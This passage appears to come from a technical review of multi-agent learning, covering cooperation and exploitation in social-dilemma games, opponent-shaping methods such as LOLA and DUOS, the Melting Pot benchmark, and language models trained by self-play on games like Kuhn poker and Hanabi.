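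Language models have an advantage over self-play agents in these games because they have learned from human writing, which may include the conventions of well-known games. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on Hanabi and reports that a small model with 4 billion parameters came within 3 points out of 25 of the leading models after further training on a dataset built for the game. It also reports that the benefit carried over to other kinds of task, a form of transfer that no agent trained from scratch in Hanabi or Overcooked has shown. But the small model learned from a fixed dataset rather than by adapting to a co-player, so the gain does not come from an autocurriculum.

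Its cross-play test is also limited. It starts with one weaker model and adds more and more copies of a stronger one, and the paper calls for a more systematic study that mixes models of different strengths. Two models trained on much the same text may share conventions that a person or a differently trained model would not follow, so a good score between them could overstate how well they work with strangers.

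## Social dilemmas: learning when interests partly conflict

In Hanabi and Overcooked, agents fail with unfamiliar partners because they have learned different habits. In a mixed-motive game, an agent may also betray its partner because doing so earns it a higher reward, so agents need a reason to cooperate as well as the skill.

### Why selfish learners drift to defection

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs follow a simple rule: a player gets 1 point, plus 3 if the partner cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. If the player cooperates with probability p and the partner with probability q, the player's average payoff is

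1 + 3q − p

Each player controls only its own probability of cooperating, p, and lowering p raises its payoff whatever its partner's probability, q, is. Suppose both players start at 0.9 and each lowers its probability by 0.1 per update. Each would gain 0.1 if its partner stayed the same, but the partner's identical change lowers its payoff by 0.3, so both payoffs fall from 2.8 to 2.6. This continues until neither player cooperates and both get 1. Neither can discover the mistake by testing its own changes, because each change does earn it 0.1 more than staying put would have.

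The best-known way to sustain cooperation in repeated play is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Independent learners rarely find it. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of these learners on a repeated game that pays each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The pairs averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs. The researchers call such agents naive learners because each one treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

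### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing an option. In most real dilemmas, people also have to learn how to cooperate or how to take advantage of someone, and one may be harder to learn than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind built two small video games to study this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Three of them co-wrote the manifesto two years later.

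They define a social dilemma by four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S what that cooperator gets. A game is a dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

Players have a reason to defect out of greed when exploiting a cooperator earns more than mutual cooperation (T > R), and out of fear when mutual defection earns more than being exploited (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. A video game has no payoff table, so the researchers trained some agents in conditions that favoured cooperation and others in conditions that favoured defection, then paired them in every combination and measured what each earned. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if these measured payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma.

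In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam. A player hit twice leaves the game for a while, which earns the shooter no points but lets them collect apples alone. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out, and measured aggression by how often the agents fired. After 40 million steps, agents were highly aggressive when apples were scarce and removals were long, and much less so when apples were plentiful and removals were short. When apples grew back very quickly, one player couldn't collect them all, so there was little reason to remove the rival.

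In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey. When a wolf catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or when they could be farther from the prey and still get the reward. They learned to cooperate in two ways, either by meeting first and then hunting together or by having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other.

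The researchers also changed the learners while keeping the games the same.

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More aggression | Less hunting alone |
| More weight on future rewards | More aggression | More hunting alone |
| Larger store of past experience | Less aggression | Less hunting alone |

Leibo and colleagues argue that larger networks favour whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, collecting apples hardly depends on the other player, but hitting a moving rival takes skill, so agents with larger networks attack more. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier than coordinating, so agents with larger networks cooperate more. The networks were tiny by current standards, and two games cannot show which pattern is more common. But the result is a reason for caution about the manifesto's proposal that arms races could make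 agents more capable, because greater capability made these agents better partners in one game and worse ones in the other.

In Gathering, the more patient agents learned to attack, because the reward for removing a rival comes later, in the apples collected while the rival is away. Game theorists usually expect the opposite, that players who care about the future will cooperate more for fear of retaliation.

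### Shared resources and agents that dislike inequality

Dilemmas among larger groups are harder because one agent's restraint makes little difference. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) designed two five-player games that other researchers have since used widely.

In Harvest, the players share an orchard where apples grow back only near other apples. In each step, an empty spot with three or more apples nearby has a 5% chance of growing a new one, so it takes 20 steps on average. With two apples nearby it takes 50 steps, with one it takes 200, and with none the apple never comes back. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a group that strips a patch early loses it for the rest of the game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes waste from a separate body of water, and a player who is cleaning cannot pick apples.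 In both games, players can fire a beam that takes 50 points from the player it hits and 1 point from the shooter.

Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents wanted, using a model of fairness from behavioural economics. If agent i collects rᵢ and there are N agents, its adjusted reward is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

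The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt. The best values they found were α = 5 and β = 0.05.

An invented example shows why envy leads to policing. One player takes 10 apples and the other four take 2 each. For a purely envious player with 2 apples, the gap of 8 gives a penalty of 5/4 × 8 = 10, so its adjusted reward is −8. If it fines the greedy player, its own reward before adjustment falls to 1 and the greedy player's falls to −40. It then trails only the other three players, by 1 each, so its adjusted reward rises to 1 − 5/4 × 3 = −2.75. A selfish player's reward would fall from 2 to 1, so it would learn not to fine. In the actual games, agents compare running totals in which recent rewards count most.

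One envious agent out of five was enough to keep the Harvest orchard going, because it fined the players who took too much. The fines were very wasteful, since each successful one destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where a fine may stop a player from picking apples but does not teach it to clean. Guilt did help there, and in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned and the group earned a large total reward. But most of the group had to be guilty, since Hughes and colleagues found guilty agents easy to exploit.

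The adjusted reward seems to work as an early warning. The damage from overharvesting comes long after the apples are gone, so a learner struggles to connect it to the harvesting, but the envy and guilt signals come immediately. When the researchers delayed these signals, the benefit disappeared.

The cooperation therefore depended on the designers, who wrote the two penalties into the reward, let every agent see the others' running totals, provided the beam, and chose how many agents of each type to include. They left open whether such preferences could evolve by themselves.

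In the 2025 inclusive-fitness work, the reward also gives agents a reason to cooperate with others that share their genes. In a second experiment, Rosseau and colleagues gave each agent a single strategy for all its partners, so that it could not favour relatives, and varied how often agents met others with the same genotype. The network had eight communities of eight agents, and each community had its own genotype, made up of three genes that each had two possible variants. Agents had nine neighbours on average. Cooperation rose when agents mostly met members of their own community.

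Under Hamilton's rule, cooperation is favoured when the benefit times the average share of common genes exceeds the cost. If links form equally often inside and outside communities, an agent shares about 49% of its genes with an average neighbour, so the benefit must be about twice the cost. If links inside are ten times as likely, about five of the nine neighbours are identical to the agent, the average rises to 75%, and the benefit needs to be only about 1.3 times the cost. Agents don't have to work out whom to trust, because the network already links them mostly to identical agents.

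### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule rather than the reward. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), makes an agent account for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns.

A simplified repeated game with the payoff rule from the start of this section shows how the method leads to reciprocity. Agent A cooperates with probability x after B has cooperated and with probability y after B has defected. B has no memory and cooperates with probability q in every round. A then cooperates in a share qx + (1 − q)y of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

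A: 1 + 3q − qx − (1 − q)y

B: 1 + 3(qx + (1 − q)y) − q

As q rises, B's payoff changes at the rate 3(x − y) − 1, so B gains by raising q once x exceeds y by more than 1/3. But a naive A never reaches that gap. It takes q as given, and since it loses 1 point with every cooperative move, it lowers both x and y.

LOLA instead has A maximise the payoff it expects after B's next learning step. If θ¹ and θ² are the parameters of the two policies, V¹ is A's payoff and Δθ² is B's expected step, A maximises

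V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² · ∂V¹/∂θ²

A's policy affects B's learning step, and accounting for this adds a term to A's update. The term is the product of three numbers: how much A gains when B cooperates more, how strongly a change in A's policy affects B's incentive to cooperate, and B's learning rate. In the example, the first number is 3 − x + y, and the second is 3 for x and −3 for y. The term therefore pushes x up and y down, which moves A toward rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. The table shows how both agents' policies change from a start of 0.5 when A uses LOLA, B is naive, and both learn at a rate of 0.1.

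| Updates | A cooperates after cooperation (x) | A cooperates after defection (y) | B cooperates (q) | B's incentive to cooperate more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.35 | +0.11 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.36 | +0.67 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.43 | +0.99 |

B keeps learning to defect for two updates and then turns around, though its learning rule is the same throughout.

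In the full experiment, both agents remembered the previous round. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for constant cooperation. Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent each get 1 point for taking any coin but lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

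That figure depends on direct access to the partner's policy. When the agents had to estimate it from the partner's moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. *LOQA* (2024) describes later methods that address these problems. One blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees, and COLA is meant to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent.

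Anticipating a partner's learning could have started an arms race, with agents that expect their partners to use LOLA, then agents that expect those agents, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested the first of these steps in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
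| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and an agent that anticipates LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner does better by switching to LOLA, but when two LOLA agents are paired, either one does worse by switching to a higher-order version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Agents therefore gain nothing by going beyond LOLA, at least among methods that improve by small adjustments. The researchers did not test opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA, and they expect that such ways may exist.

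### Extortion and cooperation

The second row of that table shows that LOLA earns more than a naive partner. In the simplified game, A can also do better than full reciprocity against such a partner. Suppose A cooperates 70% of the time after B cooperates and 20% of the time after B defects. B gets 2.1 per round if it always cooperates and 1.6 if it always defects, so it learns to cooperate. A then earns 3.3, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.4. Game theorists call such a strategy extortion. Like tit-for-tat, it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, but on terms less generous to B.

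In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found that extortion can be a stage on the way to cooperation. Their agents were sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, and they played the prisoner's dilemma 100 rounds at a time. Each agent spent half its training with another learning agent and half with simple players that followed randomly chosen fixed rules, without being told which kind it was facing. The learning agents eventually cooperated with each other.

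The researchers then repeated the process in separate stages:

1. An agent that trained only with the simple players learned to work out each one's rule during a game and respond in the best way.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts within a game can be pushed into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

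Agents that trained only with another learner went straight to mutual defection, as did agents that were told who their partner was and so didn't need to infer it. The experiment is the best evidence so far that adaptive co-players can teach selfish agents to cooperate, because the agents' rewards include no term for fairness or kinship. However, the researchers supplied the pool of simple players whose variety started the process, and they tested the agents in only one small game.

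*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further and used training to discover the learning rule itself. Its system, DUOS, changes its policy after each match using only its own experience, without seeing its opponent's policy or payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both sides began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers made DUOS play its final policy from the first match on, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the way DUOS changed its policy led the naive learner to cooperate.

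With a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% cooperation in the final rounds, and copies from different training runs cooperated with each other in much the same way. This passes the cross-play test that self-play agents failed in Hanabi. But during self-play training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of both payoffs, which gave the copies identical interests, whereas each Google agent was rewarded only for its own success.

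The study also tested whether the rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma transferred to other games. With no further training, it came third of seven in a Chicken tournament and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt it outscored every opponent it met by taking a safe 3 points and leaving its partner with 0, whereas other methods cooperated to earn 4 points each. In the Coin Game, where DUOS needed a different type of rule and separate training, it learned nothing beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. So the skill carried over to games of the same size and shape, and part of it was a tendency to outscore the opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a language-model agent can also learn to exploit a learning opponent.

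### Melting Pot

Most of these experiments test agents with copies of themselves or with the kinds of co-player they trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) offered a broader test. It applied the manifesto's observation that agents form part of each other's environment to testing instead of training. Training new co-players for an existing game takes less work than building a new game for every test.

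Melting Pot separates a game's map and rules, called the substrate, from a background population of agents that the designers train and keep hidden. Researchers can train their own agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents must then play with the background population without further learning. There are more than 80 of these test scenarios, for two to sixteen players, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In some, the tested agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers, while in others they are visitors who must fit in with an established group. A third kind fills the whole game with copies of one agent to show what happens if everyone behaves that way. The Concordia contest for language-model agents, described in the background section, used a similar mixture of majorities and minorities.

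Leibo and colleagues found that the tests revealed weaknesses that did not show up in training scores. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped less well with unfamiliar co-players than agents trained to maximise their own. An argument Hughes and colleagues made in 2018 may explain this: agents trained on a group reward come to depend on what their particular co-players do, whereas agents trained among selfish learners have at least met others that exploit them.

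Melting Pot tests agents with new co-players in a familiar game, so it cannot show that a skill transfers to other games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still assumes that agents already know the game. The main score is also a weak measure of cooperative skill, since it counts only the rewards of the agents under test. If a visitor and seven residents would each earn 10 points, but the visitor finds a way to take 20 and leave each resident with 5, its score doubles while the total falls from 80 to 55. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the effect on the background population, but as a secondary check.

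### Exclusion, collusion and coercion

Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents can use cooperative skill to exclude others, and that it can be hard to learn to cooperate without also learning to coerce, which draws on some of the same abilities. Their introduction presents these as risks of cooperation research in general and does not tie them to autocurricula, but the simulated agents provide examples of both exclusion and coercion.

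Two of Melting Pot's versions of Harvest let players exclude others, because the apples grow in rooms with defensible entrances. In one version a single player can guard a room, and in the other it takes two. Guards can prevent overuse by keeping everyone else out. When two players guard a room, they cooperate by trusting each other and limiting how much they pick, while the players outside get no apples from that room.

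DUOS's behavior resembles collusion, since it cooperates with its copies and exploits a naive learner. In a market with many copies of one such agent, the copies could cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents never agreed to collude and Lee and colleagues did not test groups larger than two.

Coercion is the clearest case. In the simplified game, tit-for-tat means x = 1 and y = 0, and the extortionate strategy above means x = 0.7 and y = 0.2. An agent that can learn tit-for-tat can also learn extortion, and which one it ends up using depends on whether its partner can retaliate. In the Google experiment, agents learned extortion first and needed equally capable partners to move past it. Agents might therefore use the skill to exploit others if training stops halfway or if they are placed among weaker partners after training.

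### How far the sequence of dilemmas has gone

Leibo and colleagues predicted in 2019 that each solved dilemma would create another, and they called the policing in Harvest a hint of emerging institutions. Harvest does contain a second dilemma like the one over the warden's pay, because the shooter loses 1 point for each fine while everyone benefits from the apples the fine saves. The selfish agents never solved this dilemma, so the researchers solved it by giving some agents a motive that made policing worthwhile. A third dilemma could not arise, because agents in Harvest can move, turn and fire but cannot pay a guard, bribe one or vote one out.

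Weis and colleagues' agents learned to adapt, then to extort, then to cooperate, though their rewards did not specify this sequence. Each stage created the problem that led to the next, as the manifesto describes. The sequence lasted longer than LOLA's arms race, but it ended at cooperation because two agents that cooperate reliably have nothing more to learn from each other.

These results are evidence for one or two links in the chain, but they give little indication of whether it would continue in a richer world. The obvious next test is a version of Harvest in which selfish agents can collect contributions, appoint a guard and dismiss one who takes bribes. It would show whether solving one dilemma leads them into another, and whether later dilemmas are harder than the first. Lee and colleagues leave to future work even the tests of their method on the ordinary versions of Harvest and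 Cleanup.

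## Language models that learn to reason by playing against themselves

Most of the agents described so far learned from scratch in one simulated world, and nobody could test them on anything outside it. For example, an agent that picks apples by moving, turning and firing has no way to answer a mathematics question. Language models can answer such questions and also play any game whose rules and moves fit into text. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on simple games against copies of themselves, then tested them on mathematics and science questions unrelated to the games.

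This is a much harder test of transfer than any new game in XLand. The result is also harder to interpret, because the models had been trained on a lot of mathematics before they played their first game.

### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), uses three games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker has only three cards, and each player puts in one chip and can bet one more. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources that each of them values differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

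The same model plays both sides. On each turn, it receives a text description of the position and which player it is, then writes out its reasoning and a move. A program reads the move, updates the game and gives the model the new position to play as the other player. At the end, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write the winner's reasoning and moves and less likely to write the loser's, without grading the reasoning separately.

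The two seats in a game rarely offer equal chances of winning. Suppose the player who starts noughts and crosses wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%. The average result is 0.4 in the first seat and −0.4 in the second. If the algorithm used the raw results, it would usually reinforce whatever the first player wrote and discourage whatever the second player wrote, regardless of quality. These effects average out over very many games, but they add a lot of noise in a small batch.

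SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b, called a baseline, for each seat in each game. After a game with result R, it updates the baseline and subtracts it from the result:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

α, slightly below 1, sets how slowly the average moves, and the advantage, A, replaces the raw result in training. With α = 0.95 and baselines of 0.4 and −0.4, the example gives these values.

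| Result | Advantage in the first seat | Advantage in the second seat |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Draw | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Second player wins | −1.33 | 1.33 |

A win by the second player is less expected, so it changes the model more than twice as much as a win by the first. A draw counts as worse than expected for the first player and better than expected for the second.

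Without the separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank within one or two hundred updates from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until the model simply answered "bet". Its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". The reward depends only on who wins, so it doesn't protect the reasoning from noisy updates. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%.

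### Gains on mathematics and science questions

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to answer questions or follow instructions. Liu and colleagues trained it for 400 updates and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of academic knowledge. Its average score across the eight tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

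For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played. They repeated both kinds of training on four more models.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
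| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation on every model, but the three base models gained more (8 to 10.5 points) than the two that had already had further training (2.0 and 1.4 points). Training Qwen3-4B-Base only on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, brought it to 43.4% and produced nearly all of the improvement.

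One explanation is that the base model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the games teach it to think a problem through and give a usable answer. The game results fit this. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses and 21.5% of its games of Kuhn poker, and a player that chose its moves at random did better in both. Across six games, the base model won 18.7% on average and the self-play model 59.5%. The standard version of the same model, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, won 57.6% without any self-play on these games. Self-play therefore improved the base model's play about as much as ordinary further training did.

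Liu and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which the model learns ways of reasoning from the games and then uses them in mathematics. Kuhn poker, for example, rewards a player for working through cases. A player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses one chip and calling loses two. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, working through cases appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics answers, while calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers. These habits became more common as mathematics scores rose, as the mechanism predicts, but the correlation does not show that they caused the improvement. A model that simply wrote longer answers would probably also work through more cases.

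### Does the opponent have to learn?

Two of the language model projects compared co-players that learn with co-players that never change, which neither XLand project did. Liu and colleagues trained copies of the model against three fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against a Mistral model and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the copies improved at first and then stopped improving, and they gained less on the reasoning tests than copies trained by self-play.

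The researchers explain this with win rates. The copy that trained against Gemini won none of its games after 16 updates and 62.5% after 384, which they took as a sign that it was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits. Throughout training, the self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against its own version from 16 updates earlier. The self-play figures are weaker evidence than the scores, since a model that had stopped learning would also win half its games against its recent self.

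Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger control with *MARSHAL*, a similar system from Tsinghua University and several partners. They trained one model on noughts and crosses by self-play and another against a fixed expert. The scores below are averages for games in which the model moves first, except in Mini Hanabi, a small version of the card game, where it plays with a copy of itself.

| Game | Trained by self-play | Trained against a fixed expert |
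|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses (training game) | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 | 20.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |

The model with the fixed opponent became better at the game it practised and worse at the other two, though the results on poker were mixed. When the training game was Kuhn poker, the model with the fixed opponent scored exactly zero in every other game. These zeros suggest that it had stopped producing sensible moves, so part of the difference may be due to a breakdown in training. Still, both projects found that a learning opponent produced broader skill than a fixed one, which supports the manifesto's claim that adapting co-players add something.

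### GameSmith: new games and stricter controls

SPIRAL and MARSHAL each trained on only three games, all written by people. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit.

In GameSmith, GPT-5 proposes a game and writes the code for it inside one of three templates: placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, or trading. The template fixes how the program handles hidden information and assigns rewards. GPT-5 can fill in only the parts specific to each game, such as which moves are legal and who has won. In one of the new games, a player who completes a square of one colour loses. In another, each hand's cards are added up and the total is divided by a fixed number, and the hand with the highest remainder wins.

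Li and colleagues then check that the code matches the description. A second model writes the game again from the same description without seeing the first version, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever give different results. To test their checks, they planted errors in the three original games. When they swapped winners and losers, which would have trained a model to lose, this comparison was the only automatic test that caught the error. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, of which 26 were kept. Together with the original three and many variations of rules, size and notation, these gave 336 versions.

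This partly fills the role that the manifesto gave to co-players. The variety of games comes from the templates and from what GPT-5 knows about games, while self-play supplies only the opponents. The new games help keep those opponents useful for training, though. On the three original games, the share of draws during self-play rose from around 10% to between 25% and 31%, depending on the model, which left the models little more to learn from those games. On the new games, it stayed between about 3% and 15%.

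The student model first imitates transcripts of Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then plays against a copy of itself, as in SPIRAL. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of imitation data, each with the same amount of text from the same teacher, and averaged the scores over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and tracking changing positions.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average |
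|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on the three SPIRAL games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the teacher on problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on GameSmith's games | 62.5% |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's baseline | 62.7% |
| The same, then self-play with GameSmith's own baseline | 64.9% |

The whole process added 19.4 points, 17.0 from imitating the teacher and 2.4 from self-play. Imitating the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems would have added 15.3, so using games instead added 1.7. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, which needs neither games nor opponents.

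The student that copied only the moves did much worse than the untrained model. It had learned to answer immediately, nearly always within the first few words. This is the same failure as thinking collapse, with a different cause, and it suggests that the habit of reasoning in writing is what transfers from the games.

These results also cast doubt on SPIRAL's comparison with imitation. Li and colleagues used the same three games and the same teacher as SPIRAL, and imitation alone gained 15.1 points, compared with 5.7 in SPIRAL. The two projects used different tests and amounts of training, so these figures are not directly comparable. But self-play on the three games added only 1.9 points to the larger gain from imitation.

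The other three models in the study show how much the answer depends on the starting point.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation, not games | Imitation, new games | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Self-play raised every model's score, by between 0.3 and 2.8 points. For the Mistral model, training on ordinary reasoning problems worked much better than training on games, even after self-play. Li and colleagues scored the imitation models at the end of training but took the self-play scores from checkpoints selected along the way, which could slightly exaggerate the benefit of self-play. But in a second version of the experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base still ended 2.5 points above its starting score, so selection probably does not explain the whole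 gain.

Games have the advantage that a program can determine the winner automatically, whereas the other problems came from collections in which people had already supplied the correct answers. Training on games also raised the mathematics score more, to 45.7% compared with 40.6%, even though 43% of the comparison data was competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the betting and trading games helped because players have to do arithmetic to work out their scores. With the number of transcripts fixed, increasing the variety from four families of games to 23 raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%.

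GameSmith's own baseline explains why self-play worked at all on so many games. With hundreds of versions, each one comes up rarely, so a separate running average for each is soon out of date. With SPIRAL's baseline, the model scored below its starting point for most of the training. The new baseline combines the average result ȳ from K other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction m, which a simple formula makes from the game's features:

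b = (Kȳ + κm) ÷ (K + κ)

With K = 4 and κ = 4, the average of the four other games and the formula's prediction count equally, so if the average is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The algorithm also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is, so a good move from a bad position gets more credit.

The models did not become strong players. On versions of the games it had not trained on, the final GameSmith model won 42.5% of its short matches against the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B, up from 39.7% before self-play.

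### Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

A model can win with a rule of thumb that is useless elsewhere, such as "a bet usually means a strong hand". *STRATAGEM*, by Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), tries to reinforce the reasoning that carries over. GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and gives each player two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning uses general ideas, such as listing the cases and computing expected values. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The training signal becomes

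φA + 0.2ψ

where A is SPIRAL's advantage. A win with an advantage of 0.6 counts for 0.8 if both scores are at their maximum and for −0.2 if both are at their minimum, so a player can win and still have its reasoning discouraged. The formula has an odd effect on losers, though. A loss of −0.6 becomes −0.4 with the best possible scores and −0.2 with the worst, so the better reasoning gets the larger penalty.

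The trained model got 20% on AIME 2024, up from 10%, and 13.3% on AIME 2025, up from 3.3%. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so each gain is three more correct answers. The model also improved by 10 points on a coding test. Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code and got 45% on AMC 2023, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. One small test cannot overturn the original result, but it shows how much these gains can vary between laboratories.

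Stratagem also moves further from the manifesto's idea. The opponent still creates the problems, but GPT-4 selects which solutions to keep, using a human-written description of good reasoning.

### Learning to work with other models

SPIRAL and Stratagem train only on zero-sum games. Even their negotiation game rewards a player for doing better than its partner. If a trade gains one player 3 and the other 5, the first falls behind. This training therefore doesn't reward finding the trade that is best for both.

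MARSHAL adds a cooperative game, Mini Hanabi, to noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker. Training started from Qwen3-4B, which could already reason before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested the trained model alone and inside two existing multi-model systems: one in which two models debate and a judge decides, and AutoGen, in which models discuss a problem together. The table gives averages over seven sets of mathematics and knowledge questions.

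| Setting | Before training | Trained with SPIRAL | Trained with MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.74% | 63.75% | 62.79% |
| Debate | 72.45% | 73.41% | 75.96% |
| AutoGen | 79.14% | 80.05% | 82.15% |

The MARSHAL model did slightly worse than the SPIRAL model when working alone, but better in both group settings. This is some of the best evidence that playing with and against others teaches a skill for dealing with them that carries over beyond games. Yuan and colleagues give examples from the models' reasoning. In Hanabi, a model learned to ask what a partner meant by a hint. In AutoGen, a model guessed that its partner was unsure when the partner gave an answer but left out the word that ends the conversation. In debates, the trained models ignored what the other side had said less often.

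Yuan and colleagues also suggest that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for teamwork, but the evidence for this is weaker. The model trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, scored 81.54% in AutoGen, the same as the model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative one. The researchers also tested Hanabi only with two copies of the same model, so the scores in that game may depend on conventions that only those copies share.

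### Proposers and solvers

A related family of methods replaces board and card games with problems that the model invents in one role and solves in another. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, the model writes short programming tasks for itself, and running the code shows whether an answer is right. Li and colleagues describe variants that reward agreement among the model's own answers, or set a proposer against a solver or a critic. Similarly, in self-play for software repair, one role breaks a working program, the other repairs it, and the program's tests show whether the repair succeeded.

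The proposer's reward should favor problems of the right difficulty. Under one simple rule, the reward is the fraction of the solver's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. If the solver tries each problem eight times, for example, the reward is the number of failures divided by eight, unless all eight attempts fail.

| Successful attempts | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 |
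| 1 | 0.875 |
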